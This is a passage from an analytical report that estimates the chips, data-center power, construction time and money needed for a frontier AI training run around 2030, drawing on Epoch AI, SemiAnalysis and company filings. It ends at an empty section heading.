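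The target run needs far less. The largest data centers run about 1.5 million H100e on roughly a gigawatt, so the 12 million needed for the run would take about 8 gigawatts. By Patel's figures, 28 machines could make those chips in a year. The chips would require 440,000 3-nanometer wafers, about as many as the world produced in the last quarter of 2025. Rubin chips do more work per watt than the chips in those data centers, so the actual numbers should be lower.

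Lithography therefore limits how long growth can continue. The number of lithography machines would rise only about 20 percent a year between 2026 and 2030. Once AI uses most of them, AI chip production can't grow much faster than that unless machines or chips improve. A developer could still carry out the target training run, but it would need a larger share of the world's chips than if production had kept growing 2.5x a year.

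The weakest assumption in Patel's calculation is that the speed of each machine stays constant. In the same interview, Patel said that the machines' capabilities had more than doubled since the early models and that ASML planned to double the power of the light source. New DRAM designs that stack memory cells vertically could also store many more bits per EUV pass, perhaps by the end of the decade. Going back to older 7-nanometer factories, which can work without EUV, would help less. Each of their chips does less work, so a model has to be spread over more chips, and more time is lost moving data between them.

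ASML could also build more machines than Patel expects. Patel doubts this because suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, rely on small numbers of highly specialized workers and don't yet believe in demand on this scale. That is partly a judgment about how suppliers will behave, and high prices may change their minds.

Other analysts identify different limits. CNAS attributes the current shortage to clean rooms, logic wafers and memory, and Patel agrees that clean rooms are the main problem in 2026 and 2027. Epoch AI's 2024 model had no separate limit for lithography, but its recent overview of AI chips lists ASML's machines among the main bottlenecks.

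### The limit for Chinese developers

Chinese developers face a tighter limit because US-led export controls restrict finished chips, high-bandwidth memory and EUV machines. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to use older lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Rubin.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Together they equal 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Memory is the immediate constraint. Half of the chips use a slower kind of memory. Of the other half, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and most depend on a stockpile of foreign memory that will probably run out this year.

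With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers provide, it could produce about 11 million. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, so the target run would use most or all of a year's output.

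More memory alone will not close the gap. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Software is another obstacle. The Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

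Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to track Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It puts the site's current capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Capacity should reach 104,000 H100e in late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. In a November report listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Ben Cottier put the site at 7 percent of the capacity of the largest data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That share matches the capacity projected for December 2026, while current capacity is closer to 5 percent.

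At 40 percent utilization, the starting run would take nearly eight months at Horinger. The target run would take six months across about 150 such sites.

Foreign chips make up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of the country's computing power. Legal sales could add more. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so even those exports would cover only a quarter of the target run.

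### What shipment figures leave out

Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates most sales figures from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. Its 90 percent intervals typically span a factor of two. It is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's chips.

A delivered chip may also be idle. Epoch AI counts chips once they are ready to install, and some then go unused until buildings or electricity are available. Others have been made but have not reached a customer. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, valued at production cost. It reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese buyers.

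The totals do not subtract retired chips either. This matters little for the overall count, because most of the world's computing power is less than two years old. But developers stop using older chips for their largest models well before the chips wear out. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, so few of the chips sold in 2023 are likely to be used in the target run.

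The totals also do not show how many chips one developer could use together. They combine chips from five designers, and those chips belong to many companies and are mostly in use for other work. The H100e unit measures only arithmetic capacity, so if Nvidia ships chips with less memory in 2027, the count will not fall even if those chips spend more time waiting for data.

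## Observed data-center construction and power supply

Training chips need a building with enough electricity and cooling. The target run would need about 7 gigawatts if it lasted six months and used the chips that data centers should be using in 2028. With other run lengths and chips, it would need between 4 and 23 gigawatts. The largest data center now in operation can draw about 1.6 gigawatts, and no site under construction comes close to 7.

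### Estimating a site's capacity from outside

Epoch AI tracks 99 large data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. Its researchers look for rows of backup generators, an electrical substation, and cooling units so large that they stand outside the building or on its roof. Free low-resolution satellite images show when workers clear the land and put on the roofs. Sharper commercial images, at 30 centimeters per pixel or better, show the number of fans on each cooling unit.

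The fans matter because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and applies it like this:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the capacity available to computing hardware alone. Facility power also covers cooling and other equipment, and is typically about 1.3 times as high. At a Google building in Omaha, the images showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow in a permit document implied almost exactly the same capacity.

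Air-quality permits list a site's backup diesel generators and their capacity, which often matches the site's peak power demand. Some companies announce how many chips they have installed, which gives the most reliable estimate. Where they don't, the researchers work out which chips the owner was buying about a quarter earlier, then estimate the number by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs.

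Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and the researchers settled on 147. Their estimates can be far off when they misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for one building. The cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

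The database held 13 sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, and by December 3, 2026, it covered an estimated 46 percent. The 90 percent interval for that estimate is 30 to 79 percent, so the database is a weak guide to the world total, though it is better for the largest sites because the researchers look for those first. The 99 sites now in the database have 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. If the missing sites provide about as much computing power per watt, the world total is around 44 gigawatts, with a range from 26 to 68. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* put the total at about 30 gigawatts a year earlier.

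### The record for a single site

The seven-month doubling time given earlier for the largest data center, or 3.3x a year, is based on only ten record-setting points since August 2024. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data to imitate measurement error, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. Epoch AI estimates slower growth, 2.5x a year, from a longer record of AI supercomputers that goes back to 2019.

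The largest site is currently Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, the company formed when xAI joined SpaceX. Colossus 2 has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100e, compared with 100,000 for Colossus 1 in September 2024. Its capacity is slightly above the trend line, which reaches about 1.4 million in November 2026. The table lists the five largest sites and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, which should overtake them.

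| Site and owner | Computing capacity | IT power | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1.48 million H100e | 1,246 MW | 0.84 |
| Stargate Abilene, Oracle | 1.02 million | 824 MW | 0.81 |
| New Carlisle, Amazon | 0.82 million | 1,037 MW | 1.27 |
| Prometheus, Meta | 0.77 million | 676 MW | 0.88 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | 0.77 million | 636 MW | 0.83 |
| Hyperion, Meta (expected in 2028) | 3.7 million | 1,632 MW | 0.44 |

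These numbers change quickly. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. The table uses the later figure.

Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Google's Goodnight site in Texas should then reach 2 million H100e in October, followed by QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa with 3.5 million in November and Hyperion with 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch AI describes this as a return to the trend, though Hyperion would still be below the trend line, which reaches about 5.3 million that month. In the 14 months between Colossus 2 and Hyperion, the largest site's capacity would double every ten or eleven months, compared with every seven months on the trend.

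Some of the expected capacity already looks late. In June, Epoch AI projected that QTS Cedar Rapids would have nearly a million H100e by mid-November, which would have made it the third-largest site in the world. It isn't among the top five in the November figures. Prometheus was due to reach a million in October but has 0.77 million. Revised estimates may explain part of these gaps, but Epoch AI says future sites are more likely to be late than early.

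If the single-site record grew 3.3x a year from Hyperion's opening, one site would reach 12 million H100e, the capacity needed to complete the target run in six months, around the end of 2028. At 2.3x a year, it would take until the middle of 2029. Both dates depend on sites that, as far as the database shows, nobody has started building, and on the developer using an entire site for one run.

### Two years for a gigawatt

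Developers have been taking about two years to build a gigawatt data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, though the shortest time was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years.

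Epoch AI measures construction time from when land clearing becomes visible or a permit confirms that construction has begun. This excludes the time a developer spends beforehand choosing a site, applying for permits and arranging for power. The end date is approximate, because Epoch AI assumes that a building will start operating 150 days after images show a finished roof, unless the cooling or power equipment is still missing.

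In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass a gigawatt of facility power by July 2026, one of them only barely. Three have done so, but Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta were still below a gigawatt in November 2026, even assuming that their facility power is 1.4 times their IT power. Epoch AI also expected Microsoft to finish Fairwater Wisconsin by September 2027, and now expects it to finish in the second quarter of 2028. These delays are large compared with a seven-month doubling time, but they would postpone the target run by months rather than many years.

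### How much power the target run needs

Three inputs determine the power needed for the target run:

facility power = H100e × IT power per H100e × 1.3

The number of H100e needed depends on the length of the run. The table below repeats the earlier counts for 90 days and six months, and adds a nine-month run at 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization.

Today's best sites need roughly 0.8 to 0.9 kilowatts of IT power per H100e. Chip specifications give a similar figure of 0.77 kilowatts. Nvidia's B200 draws 1,000 watts and does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H100, and servers, networking and other computing equipment raise the power per chip by a factor of 1.74. Hyperion's expected 0.44 kilowatts is less certain because the estimates of its power and computing capacity come from different months and may describe different stages of construction.

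| Length of run | H100e needed | Facility power at Colossus 2's efficiency | Facility power at Hyperion's expected efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 21 million | 23 GW | 12 GW |
| Six months | 12 million | 13 GW | 7 GW |
| Nine months | 7 million | 8 GW | 4 GW |

The last column is more realistic because most of the chips a target run would use don't exist yet. A six-month run on today's chips would need about 10 gigawatts for IT power alone, somewhat more than the rough 8 gigawatts given earlier. Training at 4-bit precision could cut the power considerably, but lower utilization, a real risk with so many chips, would raise it.

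EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study from the Electric Power Research Institute with forecasts by Epoch AI, expects the largest run of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts. It divides growth in training compute by growth in run length and energy efficiency:

power growth = compute growth / (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

The study assumes that each year compute grows 4.2x, runs get 10 to 20 percent longer, and efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent. The upper efficiency figure includes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training. Under these assumptions, power demand grows 2.2x to 2.9x a year from about 100 megawatts in early 2025.

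The overlap between EPRI's range and the table is partly a coincidence, because the two describe runs of different sizes. EPRI gives 4×10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Growth of 4.2x a year from there would pass the target run in early 2029 and reach about 5×10^29 FLOP, four times the target, by early 2030. EPRI's power growth would bring demand to between 2.3 and 7.1 gigawatts by early 2029, with a central figure of 4.6. That is close to the estimates for six- and nine-month runs on Hyperion-type chips.

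EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply this much electricity, and it warned that runs of 10 gigawatts might not be feasible by 2030. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, should have 2.3 gigawatts of IT power in 2028, but a six-month target run would need 5.3 gigawatts. The power capacity of whichever site is largest has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Growth from Colossus 2 to Fairwater Wisconsin by mid-2028 would be slower, doubling about every 21 months.

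A developer could combine several sites, though communication between them would be slower than within one. OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States should together exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, so a 7-gigawatt run would use most of their power. Epoch AI has also outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers first. EPRI reports that Google has linked sites 15 to 50 miles apart. Linking nearby sites avoids the limits of a single grid connection, but may not help if the whole region is short of power.

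### What holds up the electricity

The world will generate far more electricity than the target run needs. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the International Energy Agency projects in its November 2026 outlook that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under current policies, about twice as much as now. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase. A 7-gigawatt run drawing full power for six months would use 31 terawatt-hours, or 3 percent of projected data-center use in 2030.

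If AI data centers run at 70 percent of capacity on average, the agency's projection implies about 63 gigawatts of additional AI capacity by 2030. EPRI's extrapolations are higher, at 120 to 140 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2030, even though they start from an assumed 10 gigawatts in 2025, a third of Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of that year. Under either projection, total power would be sufficient for the target run, but it would be hard to deliver several gigawatts to a few sites within two or three years.

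Grid connections are the most common complaint. Before a new power plant or large customer can connect, the grid operator must study how it would change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that the median wait to connect a new power plant in the United States has risen from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. That is more than twice the time it takes to build a gigawatt data center. The International Energy Agency says planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and expects developers will not build all of them.

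Power equipment is also scarce, and the agency lists it among the shortages that limit growth. A data center connects to the grid through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Developers who generate their own electricity usually burn gas. Only GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi make turbines for combined-cycle plants, which use the waste heat from a gas turbine to produce more power. In the March 2026 interview, Patel said Google was already paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. His interviewer cited Elon Musk's claim that the wait for one turbine blade extends past 2030.

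A gas plant also needs a pipeline, which narrows the choice of sites. Patel thinks xAI chose Memphis partly because a gas line was nearby. By EPRI's figures, xAI's first training cluster drew 5 percent of the local utility's peak demand. According to a June 2025 TechCrunch report cited by EPRI, xAI faced a lawsuit for running more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in Memphis without permits. Patel says xAI later built a power plant across the state border, and expects such disputes to push developers toward places like rural Texas, where permits are easier to get.

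Many of the largest projects have yet to complete most of these steps. Oracle's planned site for OpenAI in New Mexico, known as Project Jupiter, should have 1,750 megawatts of IT power in 2028, but it had no computing capacity when Epoch AI assessed it in February 2026. OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates should reach 2 million H100e at the start of 2028. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI but probably would not derail construction worldwide.

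Workers may be as hard to find as turbines. About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site at its peak, according to Patel's interviewer. At that ratio, building 7 gigawatts at once would take about 29,000 workers. One project could hire that many, but several companies will be competing for the same electricians and plumbers. Patel called labor a "humongous constraint" and expects companies to assemble whole rows of servers, with their power and cooling, in Asian factories to reduce the work on site.

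### Whether electricity is the first limit

Works in Progress calls electricity the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found it a tighter constraint than chips. Anthropic warned in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, after two decades in which US electricity demand had grown less than 1 percent a year. By December 2025, Epoch AI had published an article arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

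*US Grid Constraints*, which Patel wrote with Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), also says the grid "simply can't add capacity fast enough". But Patel thinks developers can get around this by generating power on site with modified aircraft engines, diesel-type engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels and batteries. He counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment and expects each of the main options to supply tens of gigawatts by 2030. He also estimates that using large batteries to cover the few hours a year when demand peaks would free about 200 gigawatts of existing grid capacity, although the regulation would be difficult.

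Patel's argument depends on electricity being a small part of the cost of computing. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and the alternatives can cost up to $3,500. Patel calculated that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an hour on an H100 by 7 percent, from $1.40 to $1.50.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) puts the cost of building a 1-gigawatt data center at $35 billion to $60 billion and the cost of its energy at $0.6 billion a year. If the owner spreads the construction cost over five years, energy is 5 to 8 percent of annual costs. A gigawatt of IT power needs about 1.6 gigawatts of on-site generation, including cooling and a 20 percent reserve. For that much capacity, choosing the most expensive generators over combined-cycle turbines would add only about $3 billion, or 8 percent of the $38 billion that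 Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of IT power.

SemiAnalysis estimates that an AI cloud earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, opening a 400-megawatt site six months earlier would bring in $2 billion or more in revenue, while the more expensive generators would add roughly $1 billion to its cost.

High prices therefore won't stop developers from powering the target run, but manufacturers may not be able to deliver the equipment in time. The best evidence on delivery is what companies have already installed or ordered. SemiAnalysis reports that xAI has installed more than 500 megawatts of turbines near its data centers, and that Microsoft signed contracts in 2026 for over 5 gigawatts of on-site generation, including 2.7 gigawatts with Chevron. Google, long reluctant to use on-site gas, is installing 930 megawatts of turbines at one Texas campus and 900 megawatts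 of fuel cells in Wyoming.

The target run would need about 8 gigawatts of generators at Hyperion's expected efficiency, so Microsoft's contracts from part of one year would cover about 60 percent of that. But a contract doesn't guarantee a working power plant, and much of this evidence comes from Patel's firm, which sells data on the energy market. Still, the orders are large enough that a target run powered mostly on site is plausible by 2029 or 2030. Patel's larger claim, that power could keep up with 200 gigawatts of new chips a year, has much less support.

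Electricity seems more likely to delay particular sites than to stop the target run. A developer can pay more for a different kind of generator but has no similar substitute for advanced memory or logic chips. Epoch AI similarly found that a hypothetical national AI project could power a run of about this size without electricity becoming a bottleneck before chips.

### Data centers in orbit

Elon Musk has proposed putting data centers in space, where solar power is nearly continuous and they would need no grid connection. In October 2025 he predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. Van Berkel's July 2026 analysis finds that launch costs would not rule this out. At a hoped-for $200 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt of satellites would cost about $2 billion. But moving to space could save only a small part of the total cost, since the chips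 cost the same in either place.

Communication between satellites is the larger problem for training in orbit. Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites linked by lasers. Even in the better of two layouts, the satellite network could carry only about 1/2,900 as much data between its two halves as the ground network. Training a trillion-parameter model would be at least hundreds of times slower. Running a trained model in orbit looks more promising because one satellite could answer requests by itself.

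Van Berkel's estimate probably overstates the training slowdown for a run as large as the target. Van Berkel assumed batches of a million tokens. With the 60-million-token batches discussed earlier, the satellites would exchange data far less often for the same amount of arithmetic. By van Berkel's formula, the better layout would then be about seven times slower than a data center on the ground, instead of 400 times slower. Faster lasers could narrow the gap further.

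Repairs in orbit would remain difficult. Patel said that about 15 percent of newly installed Blackwell chips need to be removed, though some only need plugging back in. Testing chips on the ground, taking the system apart and launching it could take six months, a tenth of a chip's useful life. Van Berkel thinks that competitive training in orbit is not credible within two to three years and that even ten years is optimistic, which would be too late for a target run around 2030.

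## Company accounts: what a larger run costs and who can pay

Renting chips for the target run in 2030 would cost a developer roughly $10 billion to $28 billion, if computing keeps getting cheaper at about its recent rate. Buying a cluster that could finish the run in six months would cost around $200 billion. OpenAI's compute budget is already larger than the rental cost. Buying the cluster depends on cloud companies and lenders continuing to invest, and the cloud companies' spending is growing much faster than the cash their businesses generate.

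### Four costs of one model

Published figures for what a model "cost" can differ by a factor of a hundred because they cover different things. The narrowest include only the chip time for the final training run. Buying the cluster costs much more, but the owner can reuse it. Developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and models they never release, and their total compute bill includes the chips used to answer users' requests.

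Infobae put the chip time for OpenAI's 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, at $0.5 billion to $1 billion, assuming each chip rents for $2.50 to $3.50 an hour. Buying the cluster would cost about $8 billion, at the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power given earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power draw at about 2,090 watts per chip, including its share of the servers and networking, so the cluster of roughly 100,000 chips needs about 0.2 gigawatts.

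Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About half of that would go to research and development if OpenAI divides its compute spending as it did in 2025.

| Cost | What it covers | OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time for one final run | Renting the chips while the released model trains | $0.5 billion to $1 billion |
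| Cluster | Buying those chips, with servers, networking and building | About $8 billion |
| Research compute | A year of experiments, failed runs and final runs | About $25 billion |
| Whole compute bill | A year of research compute plus serving users | $50 billion |

### GPT-3, GPT-4 and the growth since

The most careful historical estimates come from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They treat the cost of chip time as the value that the hardware loses during the run. Newer chips do more per dollar, so an existing chip loses about 28 percent of its value each year, and the cost is approximately:

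value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the same annual loss written as a continuous rate. Electricity is an additional cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy. Over a 95-day run, a new cluster at that price would lose about 8 percent of its value, or $67 million. They estimate only $40 million, including electricity, because they also reduce the chips' starting value to account for their age when training begins.

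They repeated the exercise with public cloud prices and got costs about twice as high on average. They expect those to be overestimates, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

Experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning add to the cost of the final training run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, which brought the hardware cost to about $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4. Their GPT-3 figure is lower than the $4.6 million that Lohn and Musser calculated for renting chips for the final run alone, so when estimates use different methods, some of the apparent growth in cost may come from that difference. Staff pay, including shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total for the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, and energy only 2 to 6 percent.

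Across 41 large models, the cost of the chip time and electricity used for training grew 2.4x a year from 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs, whose prices are uncertain, raised the rate to about 3x. At 2.4x a year, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported faster growth of 3.5x a year.

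GPT-6 Astra fits the older trend better. Its chip time cost an estimated 12 to 25 times as much as GPT-4's did three and a half years earlier, so the cost grew 2.1x to 2.5x a year. Growth of 3.5x a year would have brought it to $3.2 billion. Infobae's range may be too low because the run may have lasted six months, but at the same prices a run that long would have cost at most $1.5 billion. Two models from one company are too few to disprove a trend, and the comparison mixes rental prices with lost value. Still, the cost of the largest runs may be rising more slowly than the headline rate.

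### The price of the target run

A hundred times Astra's chip time would cost $50 billion to $100 billion at 2026 prices. The lower half of that range is more likely for the target run, because the starting run would need only about 180 million hours on Astra's chips, or $450 million to $630 million. Chips will also improve before anyone carries out the run:

cost = 100 × cost of a 2026 run / (annual gain in compute per dollar)^years

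The table uses four years, which puts the run in 2030.

| Annual gain in compute per dollar | Basis | Cost of the target run's chip time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2026 prices | $50 billion to $100 billion |
| 1.06x | The slow period from 2023 to mid-2024 | $40 billion to $79 billion |
| 1.38x | Long-run rate used by Cottier and colleagues | $14 billion to $28 billion |
| 1.49x | Average since 2023 | $10 billion to $20 billion |
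| 1.66x | Top of the interval since 2023 | $7 billion to $13 billion |

The two central rates give the range of $10 billion to $28 billion quoted at the start. A developer that wanted the run sooner, in 2029, would pay about $15 billion to $38 billion.

The 1.49x rate (90 percent interval 1.36x to 1.66x) comes from Epoch AI, which added up the computing performance of the AI chips sold each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Compute per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Four years should include more than one new generation of chips, but the gain will depend on where the run falls in the cycle of chip releases.

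These are purchase prices, and rental prices can move the other way. The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30 percent in early 2026, which Epoch AI attributes largely to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a shortage kept rental prices at their 2026 level, renting the chips for the target run would cost $50 billion or more, even though the chips had improved.

Google could probably train more cheaply than this. On paper, its TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, because Google pays its manufacturing partners' costs and margins instead of Nvidia's price. An outside customer renting those TPUs would save much less, since Google adds its own margin.

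Buying a cluster costs more if the developer wants to finish sooner, because halving the length of a run takes twice as many chips, whereas renting twice as many chips for half as long costs the same. Assuming $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, Hyperion's expected efficiency and 35 percent utilization, a cluster that could finish the target run in nine months would cost about $130 billion. The cluster would cost about $200 billion for a six-month run and $400 billion for a 90-day run. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the six-month cluster would cost about $380 billion.

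At Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the cost would be about $230 billion instead of $200 billion. Both estimates are for current equipment, and a gigawatt of 2028 chips may well cost more.

The cost of owning a data center provides a check on the rental estimate. Epoch AI calculates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, maintenance and a share of the purchase price. At that rate, the 5.3 gigawatts of IT power that the target run needs would cost about $22 billion for six months, which is within the rental range above.

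### How developers divide their compute

Final training runs take a small part of spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

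Denain and Wu estimated the numerator, the cost of final training runs, by converting each model's estimated training compute into chip-hours and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A single model can change a company's share considerably. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and without the Hailuo models MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

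If the target run took the same share of research spending as OpenAI's final runs did in 2024, the developer would need a research compute budget of $100 billion to $290 billion. But the share can vary. Astra's final run would be only 2 to 4 percent of OpenAI's estimated research compute for 2026. A company that wanted a much larger run could put more of its budget into one model, but that would leave fewer chips for testing whether the design works.

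Serving users takes chips that could otherwise be used for training. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after research took more the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic uses a larger share for research. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which at most 27 percent went to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

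Those figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public. But Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and doesn't disclose how much goes to training, so the filing can't be used to check the outside estimate for Claude Mythos. Google and Meta run their AI developers inside much larger businesses and don't report those developers' compute separately. Accounts are therefore good evidence of how much money a company has for compute, but not of what any one run costs.

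Company accounts give a sense of what a training run displaces. In the first half of 2026, each dollar that Anthropic spent on compute for customers brought in almost $7 of revenue. If the company could have sold more at the same prices, $1 billion of training compute could have earned up to $7 billion. The forgone revenue is probably smaller, because extra customers would pay less and because much of the company's revenue growth comes from new models. Even so, Anthropic said customers wanted more than it could supply. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity at well above its usual prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

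Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how much customers will want. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that some competitors "pull the risk dial too far" (quoted in taekim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Less than a year later, Anthropic was short of chips. Developers may order more capacity as a result, which would help the target run if some of the extra goes to training.

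### The case that revenue and loans will pay

Revenue has grown fast enough to make a $28 billion run look affordable. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). OpenAI's was near $50 billion by October, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

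Anthropic's compute bill has also grown quickly, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Revenue that quarter was about $17 billion. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, but would have made a profit without a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year.

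Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion. If its revenue reached that level and then stopped growing, chip time for the target run in 2030 would cost 5 to 15 percent of annual revenue. OpenAI and Google could plausibly pay as much.

A developer could not pay for the cluster from revenue, but developers rarely buy their own. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to one Anthropic project, announced when the company's revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loan. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centers at five sites.

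Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, has agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the equipment debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest. The other $4.5 billion of the equipment debt has no such protection and pays 8.5 percent, so some investors were willing to take the risk on Anthropic directly in return for a higher rate.

A $200 billion cluster would need about four times as much as this project. Broadcom and its financing partners describe the equipment loan as the first in a series that could pay for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, several times what the target run would require. Most of that money isn't committed. But lenders backed the first project largely before Anthropic's revenue took off, which is fairly strong evidence that they will finance growth before the revenue arrives.

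You and Bye are less sure that revenue can keep growing at this pace. Coding agents became much more useful around the end of 2025, and the burst of sales that followed may have been a one-time gain, like the one after ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic's quarterly growth has slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. Slower growth would still leave enough revenue to pay for the chip time of a target run, but it would make lenders more careful about financing the cluster.

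### The case that debt or an investor retreat will stop it

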